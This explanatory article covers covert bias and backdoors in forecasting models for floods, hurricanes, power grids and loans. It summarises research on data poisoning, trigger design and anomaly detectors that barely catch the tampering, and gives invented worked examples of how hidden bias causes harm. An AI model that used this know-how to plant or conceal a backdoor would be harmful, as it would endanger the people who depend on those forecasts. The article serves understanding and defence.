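# Covert bias and backdoors in high-stakes forecasting models

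## What are covert bias and backdoors in a forecasting model?

Covert bias in a forecasting model is a systematic error in its forecasts that someone introduced, or knowingly left in place, without telling the users. A backdoor, one of several ways to produce covert bias, is hidden behaviour that stays inactive until a particular pattern, called the trigger, appears in the model's input. Governments, hospitals, insurers and banks act on forecasts of floods, epidemics, storm losses and markets before anyone can know whether those forecasts were right, so a hidden error can do harm before anyone discovers it.

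A forecasting model uses past and present measurements to estimate something in the future, such as tomorrow's river flow or next month's hospital admissions. Some models use physical equations, while machine-learning models derive a rule from past records, a process called training. People can bias either kind. Backdoors are mostly a concern with machine learning, where the rule consists of many numbers, sometimes billions, that nobody can read the way they would read an equation.

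A backdoored model behaves normally on clean inputs, which contain no trigger and no tampering, and misbehaves when the trigger appears. The study of backdoors comes out of computer security. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the taxonomy of attacks from the US standards body NIST, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) date the first known attack on a model's training to 2006, when the target was software that recognised computer worms. In *BadNets* (2017), Gu and colleagues showed that whoever trains an image-recognition network for a customer could plant a backdoor in it. Their network performed as well as the best available on regular pictures and passed standard validation tests, but failed on pictures that the attacker had prepared. *TimeGuard* (2026) dates the first attack of this sort on a time-series forecasting model to 2024. All of this is laboratory work, and none of the real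 incidents of tampering with training data that Vassilev and colleagues list involved a forecasting model. The targets were a Microsoft chatbot, Gmail's spam filter and the malware-scanning service VirusTotal.

### From measurement to decision

A flood forecast for a town starts with river levels from gauges and measurements of the air from weather stations and satellites. Forecasters combine the scattered weather measurements with a recent forecast to estimate the current state of the atmosphere, a step called data assimilation, and use that estimate to predict rain. A model trained on decades of rainfall and flow data then turns the predicted rain into an expected river flow for the next day. The model's operators control various settings, which might include the weight of each forecast in an ensemble. An ensemble is a set of forecasts, from several models or several runs of one model,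 that people read or combine together. Staff turn the result into a published figure or map, and an official decides whether to warn the town. *Forecasting Fails* (Arif, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes weather forecasting as a similar chain of data collection, assimilation, forecasting, analysis and dissemination.

| Stage | What someone could alter | Who is best placed | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
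| Measurement | Readings from an instrument, or the live data feed | Outsider, data supplier | Physical reach of the instrument, or control of the feed |
| Training data | Past records and the outcomes attached to them | Data supplier, employee | Power to add or change records before training; no access to the model |
| Model | The learned numbers, the training code, the random numbers that training uses | Model supplier, employee | Control of the training run or of the finished file |
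| Settings | Correction factors, safety margins, ensemble weights | Employee, the institution itself | Operator's rights on the running system |
| Output | Which run to publish, rounding, stated uncertainty | Employee, the institution itself | A hand in preparing the published forecast |
| Decision | The level that sets off a warning or a payment | The institution itself | Authority over the decision rule |

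Outsiders have the best chance of interfering with a forecast at the measurement stage, where tampering has been documented. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, two Colorado farmers tampered with and damaged rain gauges between July 2016 and June 2017 to make their area look drier than it was, because federal crop insurance pays out when rain falls short. They agreed to pay more than $6.5 million. Tampering is also suspected in Paris. *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets* (Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim, 2026) reported that the temperature sensor at Charles de Gaulle airport jumped to 22°C on 6 April 2026, after an afternoon that had averaged 18°C, and reached 22°C again on 15 April. Users of the betting site Polymarket won $14,000 and $20,000 on those readings. France's weather service filed a complaint of tampering, but nobody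 had confirmed the cause.

In Colorado and Paris, the money depended directly on the reading, and no forecasting model was involved. A false reading could also enter a forecast, though this is a small inference from the two cases. Arif and colleagues add that forecasters increasingly use independent data suppliers, which gives attackers more places to attack.

Fewer people have access to the model, but they can do more with it. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that hires an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The bank tests the model on held-back cases and finds it accurate. But the company has built in a backdoor that lets it get any application approved by changing a few insignificant digits, and it can sell this service to borrowers. An institution that wants to bias its own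 forecasts doesn't need a backdoor, because it already controls the settings, the output and the decision.

Vassilev and colleagues point out that backdoor poisoning, unusually, requires the attacker to control both the training data and, later, the inputs, so that the trigger appears when the attacker wants it. A supplier who controls the training code can add a backdoor without altering the data. If the trigger sometimes occurred naturally, the attacker would not need to alter the inputs, but could not choose when the trigger appeared.

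An attack depends on what the attacker knows about the model as well as what they control. An attacker with white-box access can read the model's internal values, while one with black-box access sees only its inputs and outputs. Arif and colleagues assume a white-box attacker in their experiments on weather models, and Vassilev and colleagues describe the assumptions behind white-box attacks as very strong. A model's supplier normally has white-box access, but someone with access only to a rain gauge does not.

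### Error, caution, bias and attack

Every forecasting model makes ordinary errors, which nobody chose and nobody is hiding, because instruments are noisy, weather is only partly predictable and models simplify. Ordinary errors can still be systematic. For example, if a model was trained on data from a dry decade, its predictions may be too low in wet years.

Disclosed caution is a deliberate bias that users know about. For example, a flood agency might add 5% to every forecast because a missed flood does more harm than a needless warning, and print that margin beside the figure. Without that disclosure, the same 5% would be covert bias. An honest mistake can also become covert bias without any change to the model, if an employee discovers that its forecasts for one river are too low and tells nobody.

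Conditional bias is a systematic error that appears only in certain cases, such as one region or one kind of day. The term applies whatever the cause, so a conditional bias may be innocent or covert.

Data poisoning means altering a model's training data to change what it learns. Crude poisoning worsens the model's performance on all cases, and Vassilev and colleagues note that ordinary performance measures usually reveal it. Poisoning can also target a small set of cases or install a backdoor. Someone with the right access can also install a backdoor without poisoning the data, by writing it into the finished model or the training code.

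An adversarial input is one that an attacker has slightly altered at the time of use so that an untampered model gives a wrong output. The NIST taxonomy classes this as an evasion attack. Replacing a backdoored model with a clean one removes the backdoor, but the replacement may be just as vulnerable to adversarial inputs, which Vassilev and colleagues find to be widespread across many kinds of model.

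The taxonomy excludes ordinary forecast inaccuracy. Its index of attacks also has no entry for an institution that deliberately skews its own settings or published figures.

### An invented flood model

Suppose an agency forecasts the next day's flow on 50 rivers and tests its model over two years, which gives 36,500 forecasts. The unaltered model is typically off by 15%, and its overestimates and underestimates cancel out. A covertly biased version lowers each forecast by 10%. A backdoored version makes the same reduction on just one river, and only after an upstream gauge sends a particular sequence of readings, which happens on six days in the two years.

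| Version | Average error | Typical size of error (root mean square) |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0% | 15.0% |
| Always low | −10% | 16.8% |
| Backdoored | −0.002% | 15.0% |

The always-low version is easy to detect from its average error. The typical size of the error is a much weaker sign because it rises by less than two percentage points, so an agency that checked only this figure against a pass mark might approve the model. The backdoored version is practically identical to the honest one on both measures because it changes about one forecast in 6,000.

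A breakdown by river would not help much. On the affected river, the six low forecasts move the two-year average error by 0.08 percentage points, while chance alone would typically move it by more than half a point. Even an auditor who knew which six days to examine would have weak evidence, because the six forecasts are ten points low on average and chance shifts an average of six forecasts by about six points. Better tests of a track record exist, but they are limited by the same shortage of cases. If the trigger never appears during the test, the two versions give identical forecasts, and no comparison of past forecasts with outcomes can distinguish them. Vassilev and colleagues' definition requires the trigger to be rare in normal operation, because otherwise it would hurt the model's ordinary performance and make users suspicious.

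Six days can be enough for a backdoor to prevent a warning. If the agency warns the town when the forecast reaches 950 cubic metres a second, a backdoor that lowers the forecast from 1,000 to 900 leaves the town without a warning.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026) show in *HydroTuring* that a river model can score well on accuracy while losing water it should conserve. They fitted two simple models to the same daily record. One conserved water, as a river basin must, while the other sent 15% of its incoming water to a sink that appeared nowhere in its outputs. They scored both by the Nash-Sutcliffe efficiency, the standard measure in the field, which is one minus the ratio of the squared forecast errors to the squared departures of the flow from its own average. A perfect forecast scores 1. The sound model scored 0.97 and the leaking one 0.93, and a widely cited guideline rates anything above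 0.75 as very good. The leak had no trigger and ran every day, which should make it easier to notice than a backdoor. Li and colleagues also observe that the largest floods carry little weight in such scores because they are rare.

### Why error does not reveal intent

An investigator who finds low forecasts on flood days still has to show that somebody intended them, because models can produce the same pattern without tampering. In *Ranked Right, Sized Wrong*, Gallant and Wilson (2026) trained a machine-learning model on 269 river catchments in western Canada and tested it on the years 2013 to 2022. Its typical Nash-Sutcliffe score was a respectable 0.75. But on the tenth of days with the highest flows, its forecasts were too low by an average of 1.3 millimetres a day (the flow spread as a layer of water over the whole catchment), while on other days they were slightly too high. The model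 had not been tampered with, but it had a conditional bias where a saboteur would want one.

The size of the shortfall also depends on how the days are grouped. When Gallant and Wilson grouped them by forecast flow instead of observed flow, the gap in the top tenth shrank to 0.25 millimetres. The days with the highest observed flow tend to be ones when the river ran higher than anyone could have expected, so almost any forecast looks too low on them. An accuser could therefore choose to group by observed flow, and a defender by forecast flow.

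The trigger isn't a clear sign of tampering either. If the upstream gauge tends to send that odd sequence of readings when ice forms on it, and flows are usually low in freezing weather, a model could learn to lower its forecast after the sequence from records that nobody has tampered with. Vassilev and colleagues report more generally that, without further assumptions about the attack, a backdoor can't be distinguished from a feature that occurs naturally in the data.

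Looking inside the model may not reveal whether it has a backdoor either. Goldwasser and colleagues proved, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that for certain kinds of model a supplier who tampers only with the random numbers used in training can plant a backdoor that no efficient test will find, even with access to the whole model and its training data. The proof concerns classification models and does not extend to every way of planting a backdoor. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, shows that when the backdoor enters only through the labels of poisoned data, a defender with white-box access can reconstruct the rule that triggers it, given as many labelled examples as the attacker used. The defender would still not know who wrote the rule or why.

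Evidence of intent therefore has to come mostly from outside the forecasts. In Paris, the temperature spikes alone might have passed for a faulty sensor, but the winning bets gave people a reason to suspect tampering. Intent is hardest to prove when an institution notices an unintended shortfall and keeps quiet. The discovery doesn't change its forecasts, so any proof will be in test reports and emails.

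## How does a skewed forecast harm the public?

A skewed forecast harms the public when it changes what someone does. For example, a mayor might leave the flood gates open, or a hospital might cancel operations to make room for patients who never arrive. If everyone would have acted the same way on an honest forecast, the error does no direct harm, however large it is.

### The cost-loss rule

Meteorologists have used a simple model of this choice since the 1950s. A user can pay a cost C for protection, or go without it and, if the event happens, suffer a loss L that protection would have prevented. If the event has probability p, going unprotected costs p × L on average, so protection is cheaper when p is greater than C/L. *Statistical post-processing of heat index ensemble forecasts* (2020) treats C/L as a characteristic of the user, since two users of the same forecast can have very different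 costs. *MW-Nowcast* (2026) applies the model to six-hour forecasts of extreme rain, and takes p to be the share of ensemble members that reach a given rain rate.

Suppose a town can spend €2 million on barriers that would prevent €10 million of flood damage. It should put them up when the probability of a flood exceeds 0.20. If the true probability is 0.30, an accurate forecast leads the town to spend the €2 million. If someone lowers the forecast to 0.18, the town does nothing, and its expected cost rises to 0.30 × €10 million = €3 million. In an ensemble of 50 forecasts, that change means 9 members predict a flood instead of 15. An equal cut from 0.60 to 0.48 has no effect, because the town puts up the barriers anyway.

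| True probability | Published after a 12-point cut | Barriers, honest forecast | Barriers, skewed forecast | Expected cost, honest (€m) | Expected cost, skewed (€m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.03 | No | No | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 0.22 | 0.10 | Yes | No | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| 0.30 | 0.18 | Yes | No | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| 0.60 | 0.48 | Yes | Yes | 2.0 | 2.0 |

Bias therefore does the most harm near a decision threshold. The expected cost of a wrong decision is L multiplied by the distance between the true probability and the threshold. A constant 12-point cut causes harm only on days when the true probability is between 0.20 and 0.32, and the expected cost on any of those days is at most €1.2 million. A bias applied only on those days would do the same harm while altering far fewer forecasts.

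The forecast probability that justifies precautions against severe weather is usually low. *GenCast* (2023), the paper on the machine-learning weather model of that name, gives typical cost-loss ratios of about 0.01 to 0.2. If someone lowers a forecast from 0.08 to 0.04, a user with a ratio of 0.05 stops taking precautions, even though the change looks trivial on a weather map.

A skewed forecast does this harm only if its users don't know about the skew. In the terms of *Quantile forecast discrimination ability and value* (2015), a user who compares the published probability with C/L, knowing nothing about its reliability, takes the forecast at face value. A town that knew about the 12-point cut could add the 12 points back and lose nothing. In the economic model of *The Social Value of Hurricane Forecasts* (Molina and Rudik, 2024), the decision-maker can correct for bias because they know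 the average forecast error and notice when it changes, but covert bias hides that information.

Some institutions have explicit thresholds for acting on a forecast. The European Flood Awareness System (EFAS) sends river forecasts to national authorities up to ten days ahead. A formal alert required, among other things, three consecutive ensemble forecasts that each gave a probability above 30% that the river would pass its five-year flood level (Pappenberger, Cloke and colleagues, 2015, *The monetary benefit of early flood warnings in Europe*). Other thresholds show up in spending. Molina and Rudik studied the 31 hurricanes that struck the mainland United States between 2005 and 2022. Compared with counties where forecasters expected almost no wind, those with a forecast of 20 to 25 metres a second received about $4 million more in federal money for protection before the storm, and those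 with a forecast above 30 received $36 million more. Hurricane warnings start at 33 metres a second, so a modest cut to a forecast near that speed could cost a county most of its protection money.

### Missed events and false alarms

Lowering a forecast produces missed events, and raising it produces false alarms. Under the cost-loss rule, a false alarm wastes the cost of protection, C, while a miss costs the user the loss, L, minus the C saved by not protecting. For the town with the barriers, a false alarm wastes €2 million and a miss costs €8 million. For severe weather, L is typically 5 to 100 times C.

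Studies of accidental forecast errors show how much a wrong forecast can cost. Molina and Rudik compared hurricane damage across counties, adjusting for the wind and rain each one received. Where the forecast wind was 4 to 6 metres a second too low, damage was $47 million higher than with an accurate forecast. Where it was 8 to 10 too low, damage was more than $220 million higher, or about $5,600 per person, so roughly doubling the error more than quadrupled the extra damage. Waste from overprotection appears smaller. About 18% of federal protective spending went to counties where the wind stayed below 20 metres a second, and protective and recovery spending together came to only about an eighth of the reported damage.

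Errors in temperature forecasts are also linked to more deaths in one direction than the other. Shrader, Bakkensen and Lemoine (2023) matched US death records from 2005 to 2017 with official day-ahead temperature forecasts in *Fatal Errors*. On days with a forecast average above 30°C, each degree the forecast was too cool was associated with 0.073 more deaths per 100,000 people over six days, about 3% of the average daily rate. Forecasts that were too hot had no clear effect. On freezing days, forecasts that were too warm were associated with more deaths.

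These results held when Shrader and colleagues accounted for official heat warnings, so the harm did not depend on a forecast crossing the government's warning level. People decide for themselves when it is too hot to work outdoors or hot enough to check on a relative, and their thresholds differ. When a forecast has millions of users, almost any temperature in the dangerous range is near somebody's threshold.

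The value of flood warnings is harder to measure. Pappenberger and colleagues estimated that EFAS would return €159 for every euro spent over 20 years. They calculated this saving, rather than observing it, by multiplying past flood damage by the share of floods that the system caught (55%) and the share of damage that a warning helps people avoid (about 33%). They also assumed that authorities act on every warning at negligible cost. Their summary gives a return of about €400, close to the most favourable of their 19 alternative scenarios. In the least favourable, where people respond only with temporary measures to keep water out of buildings, the return is two cents. Kreibich, Hudson and Merz (2022) write in *Flood early warning can significantly mitigate monetary damage* that little is known about how far warnings reduce financial damage.

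The estimate still gives a rough cost of missed floods. On the same assumptions, EFAS saves €607 million a year at its actual hit rate and would save €1,092 million if it forecast every flood. A hidden bias that cut the hit rate by ten percentage points would then cost about €110 million a year. The real cost would probably be lower, because many countries also have their own warning systems.

False alarms may also cause harm later, if people stop believing warnings. Tornadoes are a good test because roughly three in four US tornado warnings are false alarms. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) analysed tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 and found more casualties in areas where a larger share of warnings were false alarms. An increase of one standard deviation in that share raised expected deaths by 12% to 29% and injuries by 14% to 32%. However, the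 study did not observe whether people had ignored warnings.

Surveys of how people respond to warnings disagree. Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, interviewed residents within a month of a tornado warning and found that those in counties with more false alarms were less likely to take shelter. Yet these residents did not think their area had more false alarms, and Trainor and colleagues urge caution about the result. Ripberger, Silva and colleagues (2015), in *False Alarms and Missed Events*, found that people who thought warnings were inaccurate trusted the weather service less, which made them less likely to say they would act on a hypothetical warning.

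*Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) surveyed about 4,000 people in the southeastern United States and found no link between a county's false-alarm ratio and whether residents reported taking protective action. People who believed false alarms were common were slightly more likely to have acted. But in the average respondent's county, 87% of warnings were false alarms, and for about 30% of respondents every warning had been false. With so few low-ratio counties to compare, the surveys could easily have missed a real effect. The cry-wolf effect is plausible and may be large, but the evidence is inconclusive.

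Pressure to reduce false alarms can also make a downward bias look like progress. IDA, a US research organisation, found that the National Weather Service had met its goal for reducing tornado false alarms in nine of 12 years, while consistently falling short on detection and advance notice. The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* attributed a similar pattern to a higher threshold for issuing warnings, with no change in forecasters' skill. The higher threshold was a policy choice, not a sign of tampering. But a hidden bias towards low forecasts would also reduce false alarms, detection and advance notice, and a manager who looked mainly at false alarms would see an improvement.

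### Automatic payments and shared models

When a person makes the decision, a forecast that slips just below the threshold does little expected harm, because the choice was close anyway. The harm can be much larger when the forecast triggers a payment automatically. If a relief fund sends a district €5 million as soon as the forecast probability of a flood passes 0.30, publishing 0.29 instead of 0.31 withholds the full amount. Automatic payment also removes the official who might have asked why the figure looked odd. EFAS left room for human judgment by letting its forecasters issue a less formal "flood watch" when a situation worried them but did not meet every condition for an alert.

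A fixed payment also gives people a reason to cheat, as it did in the Colorado rain-gauge fraud and may have in Paris. Nobody has documented this kind of fraud against a payment that depends on a forecast, though the incentive would be the same.

Harm also spreads when many institutions rely on one model. More than 40 national and regional services receive forecasts from the European Flood Awareness System (EFAS). EFAS can be the main source of flood warnings for countries without their own system, and European officials use it to plan emergency aid before a flood arrives. An error in an EFAS forecast could mean that a country gets no warning and its neighbours aren't ready to help.

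Sharing a forecasting model makes it more likely that every agency misses the same disaster. Suppose five agencies face the same flood, and each uses a model with a 2% chance of missing it. If the models fail independently, all five agencies miss the flood about three times in a billion, compared with 2% of the time if they share one model. The average number of agencies that miss the flood is 0.1 in both cases, but with a shared model, either all five miss it or none do. Sharing also lets someone mislead all five by tampering with only one system.

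The most natural way to check a forecast is to compare it with another agency's, but this is less useful when both agencies run the same model. Their forecasts will agree even when the model is wrong, and each agency may take the agreement as confirmation. Agencies with different flood models can have the same problem if they use the same weather forecast as input. However, a shared system can have better data and more staff than a small country could afford alone, and EFAS draws on weather forecasts from several centres. No documented case shows a tampered forecast spreading through a shared model, so the size of this risk is unknown.

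### Forecasts that change the outcome

A forecast of what people will do, unlike a forecast of rain, can affect the outcome because people respond to it. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) models such a forecast as a direct cause of the outcome it predicts. The standard term for this is performative prediction, from a 2020 paper of that name by Perdomo and colleagues. As *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026) explains, Perdomo and colleagues defined a stable point at which forecasts agree with the outcomes that result from acting on them. Both honest and false forecasts can reach such a point.

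Suppose 1,000 similar people apply to a bank for loans. At the ordinary interest rate, 10% would fail to repay. At a higher rate, repayments are harder to meet and 20% would fail. The bank charges the higher rate to anyone whose forecast risk is 15% or more.

| Forecast | Rate charged | Borrowers who default | Does the forecast match the outcome? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (honest) | Ordinary | 100 of 1,000 | Yes |
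| 20% (skewed) | Higher | 200 of 1,000 | Yes |

The skewed forecast was wrong about the borrowers as they were, but the bank's response to it doubled the number of defaults, which then matched the forecast exactly. The forecast is therefore perfectly calibrated, meaning that its probabilities agree with how often the events happen. A backtest, which compares past forecasts with what then happened, would find nothing wrong.

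A stricter check on calibration doesn't solve the problem. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) proves that a model can pass a very demanding calibration test across many groups of cases and still have the largest possible prediction error once people act on its forecasts. In the loan example, the average squared error is 0.09 with the honest forecast and 0.16 with the skewed one. But an auditor who sees only 0.16 would probably conclude that these borrowers are hard to predict, since no record exists of what they would have done at the ordinary rate.

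Replacing the model may not help either. In the bank's own records, 20% of these borrowers default. A new, untampered model trained on those records will learn the false forecast from accurate data, unless it takes the interest rate into account. To discover the error, the bank would have to offer some of these borrowers the ordinary rate and see how many default.

This concealment works only if the forecast changes the outcome enough to appear accurate. If the higher rate raised defaults to only 12%, a forecast of 20% would be visibly wrong. Strong effects do occur in finance. *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* cites research by the sociologists MacKenzie and Millo, who found that traders' use of the Black-Scholes-Merton model, a formula for pricing options, moved market prices closer to its predictions. Nobody was deceiving the traders, but the case shows that a model's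 later accuracy can come partly from its use.

People can also respond to a forecast in ways that prevent the predicted outcome. If someone exaggerates an epidemic forecast, the public may stay at home, and the small outbreak that follows looks like proof that the precautions worked. Nobody can tell from that outbreak alone whether the forecast was honest. A falsely low forecast is harder to excuse, because more patients arrive than it predicted.

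### Who bears the loss

The cost-loss rule assumes that one user pays for both the protection and the damage, but in public life different people usually pay for each. If an agency leaves its flood barriers in storage because of a false forecast of 0.18, it saves €2 million for certain, while residents face an expected loss of €3 million. An agency short of money could therefore gain from a bias that harms the town as a whole. If the forecast is falsely raised instead, taxpayers fund unnecessary barriers and the supplier profits.

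Public compensation covers little of the damage. In the hurricane study, large forecast errors added $220 million to a county's damage but only about $20 million to federal recovery spending. The European Union's Solidarity Fund, which helps countries after disasters, paid €5 billion towards €54 billion of reported flood damage, or about 9%. Property owners, insurers and national governments have to pay most of the rest.

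The physical danger is also uneven. Lim and colleagues note that people in mobile homes are more vulnerable to tornadoes, which contributes to the high death rate in the southeastern United States. In the loan example, borrowers are the first to bear the extra cost. They pay the higher rate and have no way of knowing that an unbiased forecast would have spared them. Trading losses are easier to notice because they appear in investors' accounts.

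## How does a backdoor get into a trained forecasting model?

Someone can plant a backdoor in a forecasting model by altering the records it learns from or by controlling the training itself, as the outside company does in the bank example. Ordinary practice leaves both routes open. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a US intelligence research programme on backdoors, notes that developers rely heavily on public datasets and on models trained by others, and that no single organisation can practically check them all.

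### How a model learns a false link

Many forecasting models learn from sliding windows, which are short, overlapping pieces of a long record. Each window holds some readings and the readings that followed them. With traffic counts every five minutes, a window might hold one hour of counts and the next hour's counts, and the next window would start five minutes later. Training adjusts the model's parameters to bring its forecasts from the first part of each window as close as possible, on average, to the second part.

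Training reinforces any link that reduces the model's error, whether or not the link is real. Suppose that 3% of the windows in a river record contain an odd sequence of readings, and that someone has lowered the recorded flows after it by 100 cubic metres a second. A model that ignores the sequence will be about 100 too high on those windows, which adds as much as 3 cubic metres a second to its average error. A model that subtracts 100 whenever the sequence appears avoids this error without changing its forecasts for the other 97% of windows. Training therefore favours the model with the backdoor.

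Reese and colleagues use the term "natural" trojans for false links that nobody planted, like the one in the earlier icy gauge example. An attacker who finds such a link may be able to use it like a planted trigger.

The share of altered data can be much smaller than 3%. In *Non-omniscient backdoor injection with one poison sample*, Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025) proved that a single poisoned example can be enough to backdoor linear regression models and small two-layer neural networks. The theorem is about simple models and does not measure how easy it would be to backdoor a working forecasting system.

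### The attacker's two goals

Lin, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *BackTime*, set out what a backdoor in a forecasting model has to achieve. Let x be a window of past readings and y the readings that really followed. Let f be the backdoored model, and f₀ the same kind of model trained on clean data. The attacker has a trigger g and a chosen pattern p that the forecast should follow. The two goals are then:

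1. On clean inputs, the average of |f(x) − y| is about the same as the average of |f₀(x) − y|.
2. On triggered inputs, the average of |f(x + g) − p| is as small as possible.

Here x + g means the past readings with the trigger written into them, and the bars mean the size of the difference. The second goal applies only to the series the attacker wants to control, such as the traffic on certain roads. Later studies add the requirement that forecasts for all the other series stay accurate even when the trigger is present.

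An institution can measure the first quantity from its own records, but it needs to know both the trigger and the pattern to measure the second.

### Why forecasting differs from classification

Researchers first studied backdoors in classifiers, which put each input into one of a few categories. An attacker wants the classifier to give a particular wrong label, so each attempt either succeeds or fails. A forecast is a sequence of numbers, so an attack on a forecasting model can partly succeed, and researchers judge it by how close the forecast comes to the pattern the attacker chose.

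Classifiers learn from labels that are separate from the pictures or texts they describe, so an attacker can change a label and leave most of the picture alone. A forecasting record has no separate labels, because the readings that form the future of one window form the past of a later one. The attacker therefore has to put the false future into the record as measurements that look ordinary. For this reason, Lin and colleagues kept their pattern within 0.4 standard deviations of the data from the last reading before the trigger. Even a pattern within that limit could in principle hide a disaster, since a forecast that a rising river will stay near its current level would be enough to prevent a warning.

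Because windows overlap, an example can be partly poisoned. Lin and colleagues used a trigger of four readings followed by a pattern of seven, in windows with 12 past and 12 future readings. Nine windows contain the whole trigger in their past readings. The pattern is entirely in the future in one of these, partly in the past in six, and entirely in the past in two. Lin and colleagues therefore treat poisoning as a matter of degree that depends on how much of the pattern remains to be forecast.

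Timing also constrains the attacker. Unlike a photograph, which is complete before anyone tampers with it, a forecasting system's input arrives as events happen. The attacker has to choose the trigger's values before knowing the readings they will replace, and so cannot tailor the trigger to those readings.

An attacker can hide tampering more easily in forecasting data than in labeled images, because most people can see that a picture of a cat has the wrong label, but few would notice a slightly wrong traffic count. Lin and colleagues considered human judgment so unreliable for this that they used automatic anomaly detectors to test whether their tampering was noticeable.

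### The first demonstration

Lin and colleagues were the first to demonstrate a backdoor in a model that forecasts many related series at once. They assumed the attacker could alter the training data but did not run the training. They poisoned 3% of time points and 30% of the series in five public datasets, trained three neural forecasting models on each, and compared the results with models trained on clean data. Three datasets came from road sensors in California, one from weather instruments and one from an electrical transformer in China.

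| Dataset | Error on clean inputs, clean training | Error on clean inputs, poisoned training | Distance to pattern, clean training | Distance to pattern, random trigger | Distance to pattern, BackTime |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (PEMS03) | 17.27 | 18.23 | 35.62 | 21.99 | 17.52 |
| Traffic (PEMS04) | 24.34 | 22.60 | 46.82 | 30.01 | 26.17 |
| Traffic (PEMS08) | 19.30 | 19.67 | 40.66 | 34.69 | 21.48 |
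| Weather | 12.75 | 8.43 | 94.43 | 23.76 | 15.49 |
| Transformer | 1.25 | 1.14 | 2.58 | 1.59 | 1.41 |

The attack cut the distance between triggered forecasts and the attacker's pattern by 44% to 84%. On the first traffic dataset, triggered forecasts came about as close to that pattern as ordinary forecasts came to the truth. Accuracy on clean inputs fell by about 6% on that dataset and by 2% on another. On the remaining three, the poisoned models were more accurate than the clean ones, by as much as a third on the weather data. Poisoning is unlikely to improve a model that much, so training runs probably varied widely for other reasons. Small changes in clean accuracy are therefore weak evidence about the effect of poisoning.

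The random-trigger column may be the most worrying, because it suggests that an attacker might not need great skill. Lin and colleagues also tried a crude trigger made of the same random values each time, and it cut the distance by 15% to 75%. On one traffic dataset, one of the three models followed the pattern more closely with the random trigger than with BackTime's. Much of the weakness therefore lies in how these models learn. *TimeGuard* reran both attacks to test defences and found similar results on the first traffic dataset, with average distances of 14.2 for BackTime and 17.8 for a random trigger.

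The 3% figure understates the tampering because it counts only the points at which the attacker inserted something, and each insertion changed 11 consecutive readings. By that description, the attacker could have changed up to a third of the readings in an affected series, or about a tenth of the whole dataset, although overlapping insertions would reduce both figures.

Even so, two anomaly detectors did little better than chance at finding the altered stretches. Their AUC scores ranged from 0.50 to 0.65. AUC is the probability that a detector ranks a randomly chosen altered point as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. We can't tell from these scores alone whether the tampering was well hidden or the detectors were poor.

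Xiang, Yang and colleagues (2025) later supplied the missing comparison in *BadTime* by testing the same two detectors on obvious tampering, a jump of three standard deviations. The scores rose to between 0.63 and 1.00, so the detectors did work. They also found BackTime easier to detect than the original tests had suggested, with scores of 0.60 to 0.80 on three electrical datasets.

### Longer forecasts and delayed effects

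BackTime's forecasts covered only 12 steps, which is one hour of traffic. BadTime, by Xiang and colleagues, extended the attack to 96 steps and beyond, using six forecasting models and seven datasets of electricity use, transformer readings, weather and exchange rates. On these longer forecasts, BackTime reduced the average distance to the attacker's pattern only from 0.72 to 0.67, while BadTime reduced it to 0.29 and raised the error on clean inputs by less than 1%. In the longest forecasts of hourly transformer data, which ran to 720 steps, or 30 days, the distance was 0.51 with BadTime, 0.86 with BackTime and 0.96 with a clean model. In another test, BadTime still worked when only 1% of the training examples were poisoned.

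BadTime also assumes a more powerful attacker. The victim hands its data to an outside company, which trains the model and can change the training procedure as well as the data. When Xiang and colleagues replaced their special training procedure with a standard one, the distance on one dataset rose from 0.31 to 0.56. The results are therefore better evidence of the danger from a dishonest contractor than of the danger from a tampered public dataset.

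In both attacks, the false pattern starts at the beginning of the forecast. *Beyond Immediate Activation* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) separated the trigger from its effect, so that the pattern could start later and at a different time in each series. On weather data, this reduced the average distance from 23.2 with BackTime to 3.5. The gains on traffic data were smaller, between 11% and 30%, and one of the two versions did worse than BackTime on transformer data. The test also favoured the new attack because it used varying delays, which BackTime was not designed to produce.

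Liu and colleagues motivate their work with an attacker who worsens a city's rush hour by timing false forecasts on different roads, up to two and a half hours ahead. Their experiments did not go that far, because a seven-step pattern in a 12-step forecast can start at most five steps late, or 25 minutes for traffic data. They also acknowledge that each model learned only one pattern and that the attack transferred poorly from one field to another.

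### Attacks judged by their damage

In *Mind the Intention*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) measured a backdoor by its effect on decisions, because that is how a skewed forecast does harm. They studied simulated distribution networks, the local grids that deliver electricity to homes and businesses. A model forecast local resources such as solar power, software used the forecast to plan the network's operation, and the researchers then applied the plan to what had actually happened. They designed their attack, GridTroj, to produce false forecasts that would make the plan as costly as possible.

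The table gives the average extra cost compared with the best plan possible with perfect knowledge. The cost includes penalties, such as those for unsafe voltages.

| Decision | Clean model | BackTime | BadTime | GridTroj |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controlling voltage | 11.0% | 46.2% | 59.9% | 87.3% |
| Buying and storing power | 1.3% | 13.3% | 15.0% | 18.5% |
| Both, plus charging electric cars | 3.1% | 17.2% | 19.9% | 27.8% |

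GridTroj caused more damage per unit of change in the forecast than the other attacks did. A defender who ranks incidents by the size of the forecast error could therefore overlook the most damaging ones.

On one simulated day, the backdoored model forecast too much solar power, so the planning software stored too little energy in the batteries. In the evening the operator had to buy electricity at peak prices and interrupt electric car charging. The two devices that control voltage behaved as they would have with a forecast from a model without the backdoor. When Chen and colleagues assumed that the operator could not interrupt charging, the software found no workable plan.

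Among the models Chen and colleagues tried, those that generally forecast more accurately were also more vulnerable to the attack, presumably because they are better at learning any pattern, including a planted one.

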